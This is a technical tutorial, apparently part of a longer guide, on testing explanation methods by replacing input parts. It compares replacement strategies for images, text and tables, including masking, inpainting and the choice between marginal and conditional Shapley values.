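Testing every group of parts is impossible for all but the smallest inputs. A thousand parts form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples, and even testing every triple would miss a fact with four copies, because at least one copy would always remain. The tester therefore needs some reason to suspect that the model relies on a particular group.

The tester should replace parts together if they may carry the same information, like neighbouring pixels, correlated columns, or a chart and the sentence that restates it. The tester should also do this if the model may have to combine the parts, like a negation and the word it negates, or two documents that each contain half of an answer. Then the tester should replace each part separately as well, because a change in the output after replacing the whole group doesn't show that the model needed more than one of them.

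After replacing parts one at a time, the tester should always replace all the parts that seemed irrelevant together. In the OR example, both bits seem irrelevant when replaced individually, but replacing them together shows that the output depends on them. If the output changes, the tester can restore the parts in stages to find which ones are responsible.

When there is no obvious group of parts to test, SPEX can search for interactions. It writes the model's output as a sum of terms, one for each possible set of parts. The sign of a term depends on whether an odd or even number of the parts in its set are masked. SPEX assumes that nearly all the terms are close to zero and finds the others with a decoding algorithm from error-correcting codes. This works for inputs with about 1,000 parts, whereas earlier methods for interactions handled only about 20. On one question with 128 sentences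 of context, the strongest three-way interaction was between exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary. The method can fail if many interactions matter at once, and it may still need too many model runs when each run takes a lot of compute.

### What sufficiency and comprehensiveness detect

Suppose somebody claims that the relevant parts are the set $R$, and let $\bar R$ be the rest. With random replacement instead of deletion, the two scores from the first section become

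$$\text{sufficiency}(R) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}\left[f(x_R, \tilde x_{\bar R})\right],$$

$$\text{comprehensiveness}(R) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}\left[f(\tilde x_R, x_{\bar R})\right],$$

where $f$ is the probability of the original answer. As before, a sufficiency near zero means that $R$ is enough to produce the output, and a high comprehensiveness means that the output depends on $R$ when everything else stays.

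Applied to OR and XOR at $(1, 1)$, the scores detect different omissions.

| Model | Claimed set $R$ | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | {1} | 0 | 0 |
| OR | {1, 2} | 0 | 1/4 |
| XOR | {1} | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| XOR | {1, 2} | 0 | 1/2 |

Suppose a claim includes $x_1$ but leaves out $x_2$. For OR, the claim has perfect sufficiency, so the omission can be detected only from comprehensiveness. For XOR, comprehensiveness is the same whether or not the claim includes $x_2$, but the omission can be detected from sufficiency because $x_1$ alone is not enough to determine the output.

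Many explanation methods rank parts instead of returning a set, so the tester also has to choose how many to replace. *ERASER* removes the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens (words or pieces of words) and averages the results. The separate results are worth reporting because the average can hide redundancy. For example, drops of 0, 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.5 have the same mean as five drops of 0.2, but the first pattern suggests that a second copy of the evidence preserved the answer until the larger deletions removed that copy too.

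Both scores can also be high for reasons unrelated to the explanation. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) combines a model with a detector for altered inputs. On a data set of medical trial reports, the combination raised the comprehensiveness of a random ranking from 0.05 to 0.65 without changing the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, on the original task.

### Why the smallest kept set is hard to find

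If nobody has proposed a set, the tester may want to search for the smallest set of kept parts that preserves the output. A 28-by-28 image has 784 pixels and about $10^{236}$ possible kept sets, which is too many to try. Under standard assumptions, no fast search method works for every network.

Wäldchen and colleagues prove that deciding whether a δ-relevant set of a given size exists is complete for the complexity class NP^PP, which means it is as hard as any problem in that class. NP covers problems whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find, like a large sudoku. PP covers problems of deciding whether most of an enormous number of random cases come out a certain way. Both difficulties arise here, because the tester has to find the right set among exponentially many, and checking even one set exactly means counting how many possible replacements preserve the answer.

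Sampling can do the checking if the tester accepts a margin of error, and Wäldchen and colleagues show that such a margin lowers the complexity class. The search for the smallest set remains hard, even approximately. Keeping all $d$ parts gives a set at most $d$ times too large. Macdonald and colleagues prove that no fast algorithm can guarantee a factor of $d^{1-\alpha}$, for any fixed $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve.

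Their proof builds a model that contains a logic puzzle. Its input has two blocks, and it returns 1 if the first block solves the puzzle or if every bit in the long second block is 1. The original input is all ones. If the puzzle has a solution, keeping a few bits of the first block is enough to make the output nearly always 1. If it has none, the output depends only on the second block, and each randomised bit there halves the chance that the output stays 1, so the kept set must include almost the whole block. An algorithm that could estimate even roughly how small the kept set can be would therefore also determine whether the puzzle has a solution, which is a standard example of a hard problem.

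These are worst-case results about networks in general, and the difficulty depends on the type of model. For a decision tree, *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) shows that the decision problem drops to NP. Real image classifiers may also be easier to analyze than the puzzle model, but a tester who finds a small kept set for one usually can't tell whether a much smaller set exists.

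### Rate-Distortion Explanation

Exact search is infeasible, so Rate-Distortion Explanation, a method by Macdonald and colleagues, replaces the yes-or-no choice for each part with a continuous scale.

1. Give every part a weight $s_i$ between 0 and 1, and blend the original value with noise $n_i$: $y_i = s_i x_i + (1 - s_i) n_i$. A weight of 1 keeps the part and a weight of 0 replaces it completely.
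2. Look for weights that minimise $D(s) + \lambda \sum_i s_i$, where $D(s)$ is the expected distortion from the previous section. The second term penalises keeping too much, and a larger $\lambda$ gives a smaller set.
3. Estimate the distortion without sampling. The method treats the values in each layer of the network as following a bell curve, and calculates how the layer changes their mean and variance.
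4. Start with every weight at 0.2 and adjust them all by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that reduces the total.

The 2019 experiments used MNIST (handwritten digits) and STL-10 (colour photographs). For one handwritten six, the method highlighted an area at the top that distinguishes a six from a zero or an eight. To compare it with seven other methods, including SHAP and LIME, Macdonald and colleagues took 50 images from each data set, started from random images, and restored the original pixels in each method's order of importance. On MNIST, the distortion fell fastest with their method. On STL-10, it fell fastest with their method while few pixels were restored, but other methods did better when more were. The comparison somewhat favours their method because it minimises the same kind of distortion that the test measures. The method's weights can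 also describe a blend of the original pixel and noise, such as a pixel that is 40% original, whereas an actual test either keeps a pixel or replaces it.

### Searching with a limited number of runs

A more direct approach is to try many complete sets and keep the best. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compared several such searches with standard explanation methods on six text-classification data sets. Each method was allowed the same total number of forward and backward passes through the model per explanation, typically 1,000. Without a shared limit, a method could do better just by running the model more often.

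The simplest method, random search, drew random sets of the permitted size, scored each one and returned the best. It beat LIME on sufficiency in 9 of 10 comparisons, across five of the data sets and two ways of training the model. Lower sufficiency is better, and a negative value means that the model was more confident with only the kept words than with the full text. On SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, LIME's sufficiency was 20.0 points and random search's was −1.5. But on comprehensiveness, LIME beat random search on three of the five data sets for normally trained models.

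The best method overall was *parallel local search*, which starts ten searches from different random sets. Each search repeatedly tries a similar set that it hasn't tried before, and switches to it only if the score improves. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, its comprehensiveness for normally trained models was 72.8 points, compared with 55.8 for random search and 52.0 for LIME. On SNLI it was only slightly ahead of random search, at 88.0 against 87.4, probably because the texts are short. A 16-word text has only 1,820 possible sets of four words, so random search can try a large share of them.

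Hase and colleagues never replaced the question in data sets that pair a question with a document. If the question can be replaced, its importance score can be far larger than those of the other parts. In one example from Sengupta and colleagues, a deletion test gave the question 92% of the total importance, mainly because a model can't answer a question it hasn't received.

### Testing a set after a search

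A search picks the set with the best score, and part of that score may be luck. Suppose that 1,000 candidate sets each preserve the answer on 80% of random draws, and the tester tries each set on 50 separate draws. A particular set has about a 0.13% chance of preserving the answer at least 48 times, but there is about a 72% chance that at least one of the 1,000 will. If one does, the tester will report a survival rate of 96% or more for a set whose true rate is 80%.

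To correct for this, the tester should score the chosen set again on noise draws that were not used in the search. For a claim about a whole data set, the tester should also choose the set on some inputs and test it on others. Testing many parts separately also produces too many results that are due to chance, and a later section gives the corrections.

Drawing new noise doesn't help if the replacement isn't random. Hase and colleagues hid words by blocking the model's access to them, which gives the same result every time. Their searches optimised the scores they reported. Those scores are exact for the chosen sets, but a search can choose words that happen to work only with this form of replacement. Repeating the test with a different replacement would show whether the result depends on the form used.

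The comparison with chance must also account for the search. *ERASER* reports the average score of random rankings, which is a fair baseline for a set chosen in advance. A set selected as the best of 1,000 candidates should instead be compared with the best of 1,000 random sets of the same size, after scoring both again with new noise draws.

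## Choosing what to put in place of the replaced part

An ideal replacement would remove all the information in a part and add none of its own. Real replacements fail to do at least one of these. Realistic grass painted over a dog, for example, looks natural but may be evidence for another class, such as "sheep".

The choice of replacement can reverse the result even for a very simple model. One example is $f(x) = 3x_1 + x_2$ at the input $(0.1, 0.9)$, where both parts range from 0 to 1. Setting a part to zero lowers the output by 0.3 for $x_1$ and by 0.9 for $x_2$, so $x_2$ looks three times as important. Adding a random number between 0 and 1 to a part raises the output by 1.5 on average for $x_1$ and by 0.5 for $x_2$, so $x_1$ looks three times as important. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) work through the general case for linear models. With zeros, a part's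 effect depends on its weight times its value, and with added noise it depends on the weight alone. They conclude that each replacement favours a different group of explanation methods.

### Images

The simplest replacement is one flat colour, usually black, grey or the average colour of the data set. It removes everything inside the region and takes a single run of the model. However, it leaves a sharp outline of the region and adds a flat patch that few photographs contain. It also has no effect where the image already has that colour. For example, painting the black background of a brain scan black gives the same image, so the output doesn't change whether or not the model uses the background.

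Some networks respond to flat patches as if they were evidence, so a flat colour can be a good replacement for one network and a poor one for another with the same design. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reproduces an example from *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) in which the classifier ResNet-50 receives a photograph of a flatworm with some regions removed. It gives wrong answers such as "crossword", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", whether the removed regions are the most relevant, the least relevant or random. *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) compared a standard ResNet50 with one whose training had included many artificially altered images. Only the second still confidently predicted the right class when the average colour covered much of the picture.

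Filling each region with its own average colour hides less from the model than filling every region with the same colour. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) divided images into segments and covered a growing number of them with white, black, red, green, blue, pink, a random colour for each segment, or each segment's own average. Any single colour hid more than the segment averages did, and the gap was larger when images were divided into more segments. Small segments are nearly uniform in colour, so their averages are close to the original pixels and the result is a low-resolution copy of the photograph.

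Blur has a similar weakness. *IBO* (2024), which tests replacements on microscope images of tissue, points out that blurring obscures information without eliminating it. A blurred bumper can still look like a bumper seen from a distance. Blur is a good choice for testing whether a classifier uses fine detail, such as the texture of fur or the lettering on a sign, because it removes the detail and keeps the rest.

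Overwriting the pixels with noise removes both colour and shape, while adding noise to them leaves the original underneath. The usual choices are uniform noise, where every value in a range is equally likely, and Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, about two-thirds of draws from a standard Gaussian (mean 0, standard deviation 1) fall outside that range, and clipping them turns most of the patch pure black or white. Noise leaves the outline of the region visible and adds static, which has much more fine-grained contrast than a photograph. Testers also need to try several draws of the noise. Static and flat colour add very different textures, so getting the same result with both is some evidence that neither texture caused it.

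A tester can make the new content more realistic by taking it from real images. Drawing colours from the same picture gives plausible colours but no objects. Copying a region from a random training image gives natural texture, but the region may contain an object of its own. If most of a dog photograph now comes from a photograph of a duck, "duck" is a reasonable answer, and the lower dog score partly reflects the added duck. Blücher and colleagues suggest averaging over several draws as a possible remedy, though the computation needed rises in proportion to the number of draws.

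*Inpainting* fills the gap using the pixels around it. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) describes a version that needs little computation. It treats each missing pixel as a weighted average of its neighbours, solves the resulting equations together and adds a little noise. This softens the outline of the gap, which is useful because the shape of a removed region, such as the outline of a dog, can itself reveal the class. Generative inpainting uses a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to fill the gap with realistic content. It leaves few visible edges but takes many network passes for each replacement it generates.

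Generative inpainting also restores whatever the surroundings predict. Picard and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that recognizes huskies by the snow behind them. When the tester removes the snow, the inpainting model paints it back, so the score barely changes and the classifier seems not to use the background. When the tester removes the dog, the model fills the gap with more snow. In another example, two different masks led to nearly the same reconstructed picture, so both would get similar scores. Inpainting is therefore best for objects that the rest of the scene does not predict, and a poor choice for backgrounds.

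With some models, a tester can leave a region out altogether. A vision transformer processes an image as a sequence of patches, and the tester can drop patches from the sequence or block the model's access to them. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* finds that this distorts predictions less than painting over the region. Leaving patches out requires access to the model's code, and convolutional networks such as ResNet-50 have no equivalent.

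### Removing information and staying close to real data

Picard and colleagues measured how well common image replacements remove information and how far they push an image away from real data. They used a ResNet50 and a vision transformer, both trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and produced more than 20,000 explanations. Their 11 replacements were:

- black, a random colour, the data set's average colour, its median colour, and the average colour of the image itself;
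- uniform noise and Gaussian noise;
- the image's own pixels, shuffled across the whole picture or only locally;
- two versions that break the image into waves of different frequencies and scramble either their strengths or their positions.

They scored the explanations with two standard procedures. *Deletion* replaces pixels in order of claimed importance and adds up the model's output along the way, so a lower total is better. *Insertion* starts with an image made entirely of replacement content and restores the pixels in the same order, so a higher total is better. They measured the information removed at each step by the fall in the model's class scores. They measured how unnatural an altered image was by the distance between the model's internal representation of it and that of the nearest training image.

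No replacement did well on both measures. The replacements that removed information more effectively also moved the image away from the training data faster. This trade-off is hard to avoid because a replacement has to fit its surroundings to preserve the structure of the picture, and content that fits its surroundings carries information from them.

Insertion also depended more on unnatural images than Deletion did. On average, 80% of the Insertion score came from steps where the image was out of distribution, compared with 20% of the Deletion score. A sufficiency test, which keeps a small set of parts and replaces everything else, creates the same kind of image as the early steps of Insertion. Replacing only a small set is closer to the early steps of Deletion. A surprising result is therefore more likely to be caused by the replacement itself in a sufficiency test than in a test that replaces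 only a small set.

An image that contains only replacement content should give the model no evidence for one class over another. When Picard and colleagues fed such images to the ResNet50, it confidently predicted particular classes for most of them. A tester can do the same check in a single run before choosing a replacement.

They propose searching for an image that makes the activations in the model's second-to-last layer as close to zero as possible. The images they found for nine models looked very different, so what counts as empty depends on the model. This replacement had a better trade-off than the other 11. But part of this advantage is built in, because the search minimizes the activations that produce the class scores, and removal is measured by how far those scores fall. The method also requires access to the model's internals.

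The replacement usually matters more than the other choices in an image test. Blücher and colleagues replaced random segments and tracked the average probability of the original class. When they changed the replacement, the middle half of these averages spanned 0.188 (the interquartile range), compared with 0.074 when they changed the number of segments, 0.055 for the model and 0.037 for segment shape. The replacement can also reverse a ranking of explanation methods. Integrated Gradients came first of three methods when regions from training images replaced the most influential parts, and last when a diffusion model filled them in.

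Blücher and colleagues tried to remove this dependence by combining the two procedures into one score, which gave consistent rankings across 40 setups. Picard and colleagues tested the same score with their own replacements and found that the rankings still changed from one replacement to another. They think Blücher and colleagues' test lacked replacements that remove a lot of information.

### Text

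Deleting a word removes it completely and works with any model, including one the tester can only query over the internet. But unlike the alternatives, deletion shortens the text, which moves the later words to new positions. It also often breaks the grammar.

A *mask token* is a special symbol that stands for a missing word. The widely used language models BERT and RoBERTa were trained to fill in such gaps, so the symbol appeared many times in their training, but it usually does not appear when a classifier built on them is trained for its task. Hase and colleagues give the extreme case of a BERT model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. Masking the only word always leaves the mask token alone. That input is not in the training data, so the model's answer depends largely on its random starting weights and training settings.

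A *zero embedding* sets the numbers that represent a word inside the model to zero. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020) found that this often gave high importance to punctuation and words such as "to". An *attention mask* leaves the word in place but prevents every other position from using it. Both methods require access to the model's internals.

Using a random word from the vocabulary requires no such access, but it usually makes the sentence ungrammatical or nonsensical. The word may also add new evidence, as "dreadful" would in a film review. Averaging the model's outputs over many random words reduces the influence of any one of them.

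The most natural option is to fill the gap with words that a language model predicts would fit. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* takes these words from BERT and averages the classifier's output over them, weighted by their probability. Running the classifier on all 30,522 entries in BERT's vocabulary would be too slow, so the method uses only words with a probability of at least 0.00001. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, reached the same conclusions with the ten most likely words, which still requires ten classifier runs for every word tested.

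This approach has trouble with predictable words. If the language model gives the original word a probability of $p$, the average output change is

$$\Delta = (1 - p) \times (\text{average change over the other suggestions}).$$

In a sentence about preparing hot air balloons for takeoff, BERT gave the original word "hot" a probability of 0.9997. Even if every other suggestion moved the classifier's score from 1 to 0, the average change would be only 0.0003. Pham and colleagues found that the importance scores for such words stayed near zero when they randomized the classifier's final layer, so these scores depend on how predictable the words are and very little on the classifier. BERT's first suggestion was the original word 49%, 60% and 65% of the time on their three data sets, so the problem is common.

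### Five text replacements compared

Hase and colleagues compared five of these methods. They trained BERT and RoBERTa classifiers, each with ten random seeds, on SNLI and on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labeled positive or negative. They then removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens from the test examples, keeping the choice of tokens the same for every method, and measured how much accuracy fell.

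The mask token and the attention mask cost the least accuracy. The better of these two beat the third-best method by up to the following margins:

| Model | SNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.61 points | 2.42 points |
| RoBERTa | 5.48 points | 4.72 points |

On SST-2, zero embeddings were up to 10.45 points worse than the mask token for BERT, and deletion was up to 4.72 points worse than the attention mask for RoBERTa. Filling the gaps with text from a language model did worst, regularly falling more than 10 points behind the best method. Hase and colleagues recommend the mask token or the attention mask for models with ordinary training. The differences almost disappeared for models also trained on altered inputs, a remedy discussed in a later section.

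### Whether accuracy measures naturalness

Hase and colleagues used accuracy as a stand-in for naturalness. They reasoned that, because every method removed the same tokens, any difference in accuracy must come from the replacements. That is correct, but a replacement can lower accuracy without being unnatural. Suppose the tester removes "superb" from "The acting is superb" and the language model supplies "dreadful". The new sentence is natural and the classifier correctly classifies it as negative, but this counts as an error because the label is still positive.

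Averaging over suggestions should solve this in theory. If the suggestions follow the true distribution of the missing words $\tilde x$ given the kept words $x_S$, and the classifier's probabilities are accurate, then

$$\sum_{\tilde x} p(y \mid x_S, \tilde x)\, p(\tilde x \mid x_S) = p(y \mid x_S).$$

The average is then the best possible prediction of the label $y$ from the kept words, so no other replacement could do better. A shortfall of more than 10 points therefore means that at least one assumption failed. BERT probably gave too few suggestions, or poor ones because up to 80% of the text was missing. This is a good reason not to fill large gaps this way, but it doesn't show that the filled-in sentences were unnatural inputs for the classifier.

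Judging a replacement by accuracy can also overrate it. A replacement that restored every word would cause no loss of accuracy but would be useless for a test. This may explain why the ranking changes when the gaps are small. Pham and colleagues measured the fall in accuracy on SST (the film-review sentences), e-SNLI (a version of SNLI with explanations) and MultiRC (questions about paragraphs).

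| Alteration | SST | e-SNLI | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete one token | 3.52 | 4.92 | 1.10 |
| Replace one token using BERT | 2.20 | 4.86 | 0.24 |
| Delete about half the tokens | 16.38 | 25.74 | 17.85 |

For single words, BERT did slightly better than deletion, as expected if BERT often puts the original word back. The small losses from deletion also suggest that a tester who removes one word at a time hardly needs realistic text. Realism may help more when many words are missing. When Pham and colleagues used BERT to fill the many gaps that LIME creates, the explanations improved on tests that retrain the classifier but agreed no better with the words people had marked as important.

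Fluent text can be more disruptive than nonsense. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, replaced stretches of 32 tokens in human-written text and measured GPT-2-medium's loss on the next human token. Random tokens raised the loss by 6.4. Text that the model itself had generated from the preceding words raised it by 8.7 to 9.6, and the most predictable text raised it most. The experiment concerns next-token prediction, and the generator saw only the text before the gap, whereas BERT sees both sides. Still, the result suggests that filler written by an ordinary chat model may lead the text in a direction that the rest of the document contradicts.

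Comparing methods that find important words using different replacements is also unwise. On SST-2, replacing words using BERT was the worst of four ways to find important words when the scoring deleted words, but the best when the scoring also replaced them using BERT. Pham and colleagues conclude that such scores favour the method that uses the same replacement as the scoring. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) also advises comparing results only when inputs are altered in the same way.

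### Newer language models

The mask token worked well in the comparison by Hase and colleagues, but it may not work as well for chat models. BERT and RoBERTa were trained with mask tokens, while most models that write text from left to right were not. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) nevertheless puts mask tokens into the prompts of such models, on the grounds that this creates no out-of-distribution artefacts, an assumption that needs to be tested for each model.

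Padding tokens, which normally fill unused space in a batch of texts, are a common alternative. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) repeated its evaluation of explanation methods on LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma models with padding tokens in place of zero embeddings. Its own method was still the best or tied for best in all 12 combinations of model and data set, and its ranking against the other methods stayed the same on LLaMA and Qwen. The paper avoids start-of-text and end-of-text tokens because they can attract a lot of the model's attention regardless of content. But Qwen's padding token is also its end-of-text token, so this precaution can't fully work there.

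*Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) blocks attention instead, so the tester needn't split the text into tokens again. For models that take both images and text, *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) alters the image's pixels and reruns the model on the altered image. It replaces words in the question with padding.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, compared replacements on medical data for a vision transformer, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a tree-based model. They measured how far each replacement shifted the mix of predicted classes. For images, they compared black patches with patches of the average colour. For text, they compared inserting a meaningless placeholder word with deletion. Neither option in either pair was reliably better across the data sets, so testers should try at least two replacements on their own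 model.

### Tables

In a table, the main choice is between one fixed value and a value from another row.

A fixed value, such as zero or the column's average, needs only one run but can miss a dependence. Suppose an insurance model charges more to drivers under 25 or over 75, and the average age is 45. Replacing a 40-year-old's age with 45 changes nothing, although the model uses age. Ages from other rows would reveal the dependence because some would be under 25 or over 75. Fixed values can also be meaningless. The average of a yes-or-no column may be 0.3, and the average of region codes 2 and 3 is 2.5, which is not a region. Zero can be an extreme value, for example in an income column, where it means no income. A fixed value is best when the question is about that value, such as whether the decision would change if the applicant had no debts.

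Shuffling a column, or drawing values from it at random, avoids impossible single values but can still create impossible combinations, which the next section discusses. Testing a single input this way takes several draws, but for a whole data set, one shuffle gives every row a new value.

Some models accept missing values directly, but using this option can make matters worse. In hospital data, a missing blood test may mean that no doctor thought it necessary, so a model can learn to treat the gap as a sign of good health. Sridhar and colleagues found that using the built-in support for missing values in XGBoost, a widely used tree-based method, increased the shift in predicted classes on two medical data sets. Marking a value as missing is therefore safe only if values were missing at random in the training data.

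### The options side by side

In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that a study should report its choice of replacement along with the result. For noise, that includes the distribution, its scale and the number of draws.

| Replacement | What it removes | What it leaves or adds | Cost | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Images** | | | | |
| One flat colour | All content | Outline, flat patch | One run | First pass, or a model that copes well with flat patches |
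| Each segment's own average colour | Detail within the segment | A low-resolution copy | One run | Claims about fine texture only |
| Blur | Fine detail | Rough shape and colour | One run | Claims about texture or lettering |
| Gaussian or uniform noise | Colour and shape | Outline, static | Several draws | Second test beside a flat colour |
| Region from another image | All content | Seams, possibly another object | Many draws | When the tester can average over many images |
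| Generative inpainting | What the surroundings don't predict | Predictable content, possibly new objects | Many network passes per draw | Objects that the scene doesn't predict |
| Dropped patches | All content | A pattern of gaps | One run, access to the model's code | Vision transformers |
| **Text** | | | | |
| Deletion | The word and its position | Shorter text, broken grammar | One run | Single words, or models without internal access |
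| Mask token | The word | Position, a special symbol | One run | Models that learned by filling gaps |
| Padding token | The word | Position, a symbol that may have another role | One run | Chat models, after checking that role |
| Zero embedding | The word | Position, an unfamiliar internal value | One run, internal access | Comparison with another replacement |
| Attention mask | Other positions' access to the word | A gap in the sequence | One run, internal access | Transformers with available weights |
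| Random token | The word | Broken grammar, chance meanings | Many draws | When the tester can average over many words |
| Words from a language model | What the context doesn't predict | Fluent text, possibly misleading | About ten runs per word, plus the language model | Less predictable words and phrases |
| **Tables** | | | | |
| Fixed value | The original value | Possibly an impossible or meaningful value | One run | Questions that name the alternative value |
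| Shuffled or randomly drawn value | The link to the row | Possibly an impossible combination | Several draws, or one shuffle for a whole data set | Reliance across a data set |
| Missing-value marker | The original value | Whatever the model learned about gaps | One run | Training data with values missing at random |

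## Whether the replacement should respect correlations in the data

Marginal replacement measures how the function responds when one part of the input changes and the others stay fixed. But it can produce impossible records, like the pregnant man described earlier, so some of that response may come from inputs that never occur. Conditional replacement keeps the inputs realistic by choosing new values that fit the rest of the record, but the result then reflects the correlations in the data as well as the model. For example, if the other columns almost determine a patient's height, a conditional draw barely changes it, so the output barely changes even if the model depends heavily on height.

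Most of the debate about this choice is in papers on Shapley values, which often call marginal replacement "interventional" and conditional replacement "observational". Researchers still disagree, and Sarpong and Commey list published recommendations on both sides.

### The causal argument for marginal replacement

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend marginal replacement by treating the model's inputs as causes of its output. They distinguish a person's real features from the numbers entered into the model. For example, age and work experience are correlated, so learning that a job applicant is 60 makes a long career more likely. But entering 60 in the age field doesn't change the experience field.

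Causal inference has a notation for this difference. Conditioning on $X_S = x_S$ describes what to expect after observing those values, while $do(X_S = x_S)$ describes what happens after somebody sets them. If the tester sets the inputs in $S$ and lets the others vary as they naturally do, the average output is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\right],$$

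which is the marginal formula. The tester doesn't need to know how age and experience affect each other in the world, because the derivation assumes only that the inputs cause the output.

Marginal replacement in this sense breaks only the link between the kept parts and the replaced ones. If the tester replaces height and weight together, both new values come from the same patient and still match each other. Some methods in the survey by Covert and colleagues draw every replaced column separately, or pick values uniformly from each column's range. These methods create more impossible records, and the causal argument is no reason to use them.

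Janzing and colleagues illustrate a problem with conditional replacement using two bits that are always equal, with 0 and 1 equally likely, and the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. If the tester keeps only $x_2$ and fills in $x_1$ conditionally, this restores the original $x_1$ because the bits always match, so the output never changes. In a sufficiency test, $x_2$ alone would therefore appear to be enough to produce the output, even though the model never uses it. With marginal replacement, $x_1$ would be 0 or 1 at random, and the output would be wrong half the time.

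Shapley values, which average the change in the expected output over all the orders in which parts can join the kept set, have the same problem. With nothing kept, the expected output is ½. If $x_2$ joins first, conditional replacement moves the expected output to $x_2$, which equals $x_1$, so the change is $x_1 - ½$. If $x_2$ joins after $x_1$, the output is already settled and the change is 0. The Shapley value of the unused bit is therefore

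$$\phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\left(x_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) + 0\right] = \frac{x_1}{2} - \frac{1}{4},$$

which is ¼ at $(1, 1)$ and −¼ at $(0, 0)$. The bit that the model does use gets exactly the same value, so the scores don't reveal which of the two it is. With marginal replacement, $x_2$ gets 0 and $x_1$ gets $x_1 - ½$.

The original theory behind SHAP used conditional averages, but its software approximated them with marginal averages, which are much easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues conclude that the theory should have used marginal averages too. They wrote partly to stop other researchers from changing the software to estimate conditional averages more accurately.

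They also ran experiments on linear models, where they took the true contribution of column $j$ to be its weight times the difference between $x_j$ and its average. Marginal Shapley values came closer to this standard than conditional ones, both on simulated data and on smartphone sensor readings. However, for a linear model this standard is the formula for the marginal Shapley value, so the marginal method could differ from it only through sampling error. The experiments therefore confirm the calculation but can't show which quantity a tester should want.

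### The case for conditional replacement

*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) starts from the fact that many formulas can give the same outputs on correlated data. If a table has columns for rent, bills and their total, a model can use the total or add up the other two columns, and its output will be the same on every real record. Marginal replacement gives these two models different scores, but conditional replacement gives them the same scores.

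Frye and colleagues tested this on US census data with a neural network that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. They then trained the network further, penalizing it for depending on the sex column. The new model made the same predictions as the old one on 98.5% of the data. Its marginal Shapley value for sex was zero, but its conditional values were similar to the old model's.

Frye and colleagues regard the zero as a failure because it could hide a model's bias. But the zero correctly describes the function, since the new model had stopped responding to the sex column. It is misleading only if someone takes it to describe how the model treats men and women, which also depends on the information about sex in the other columns.

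Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice a catch-22. Their example against marginal replacement is a model with three inputs, where the third is always the product of the first two. If the tester keeps the first two and draws the third from another row, it will almost certainly not equal their product, and the model must extrapolate. A later section covers the errors this can cause.

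Conditional replacement requires a second model to describe how the columns depend on each other. Shapley values for $d$ columns involve $2^d$ sets of kept columns, each with its own conditional distribution, so 20 columns require more than a million distributions. A test that replaces one column at a time needs only one distribution per column, but the tester still has to estimate each one. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that these distributions are usually unknown. A surprising result may therefore come from a poor estimate rather than from the model under test.

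Kumar and colleagues raise another problem, which would remain even with perfect estimates. Conditional results depend on which columns the tester includes, even if the extra columns are redundant. Suppose a model returns 1 when two independent random bits, $A$ and $B$, are both 1. At the input $(1, 1)$, each bit has a Shapley value of 3/8. If the tester adds a column $C$ that is an exact copy of $B$ and that the model doesn't use, conditional replacement raises $A$'s value to 5/12 and gives $B$ and $C$ 1/6 each. If $B$ records a protected characteristic, adding the copy has cut its score by more than half without any change to the model.

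A conditional replacement test is even more sensitive to the extra column. Without $C$, a random draw for $B$ changes the output half the time. When $C$ is kept, every conditional draw for $B$ returns its original value, so the output never changes.

### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right choice depends on what the user wants to learn. They say that users should choose marginal replacement, which is "true to the model", to understand one particular model, but may prefer conditional replacement, which is "true to the data", to learn about the world through a model. Their example uses health records for 25,535 people and a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index has a marginal Shapley value of zero because the model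 does not use it, but its conditional value is nonzero because it is correlated with columns that the model does use.

Chen and colleagues use loans as their example of being true to the model. A rejected applicant may want to know what to change, and the answer depends on the bank's model. They trained a model on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, to predict whether a borrower would default. For each applicant, they ranked the columns by marginal and by conditional Shapley values, then set up to ten columns to their averages in each order. The predicted risk fell much more with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one.

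This result follows largely from the mathematics, as Chen and colleagues recognize. The model was a logistic regression, so setting a column to its average changes the log odds of default by exactly that column's marginal Shapley value. Still, the experiment represents the applicant's problem fairly well. An applicant who relies on conditional scores can end up changing a column that the model doesn't use, which would have no effect on the bank's decision.

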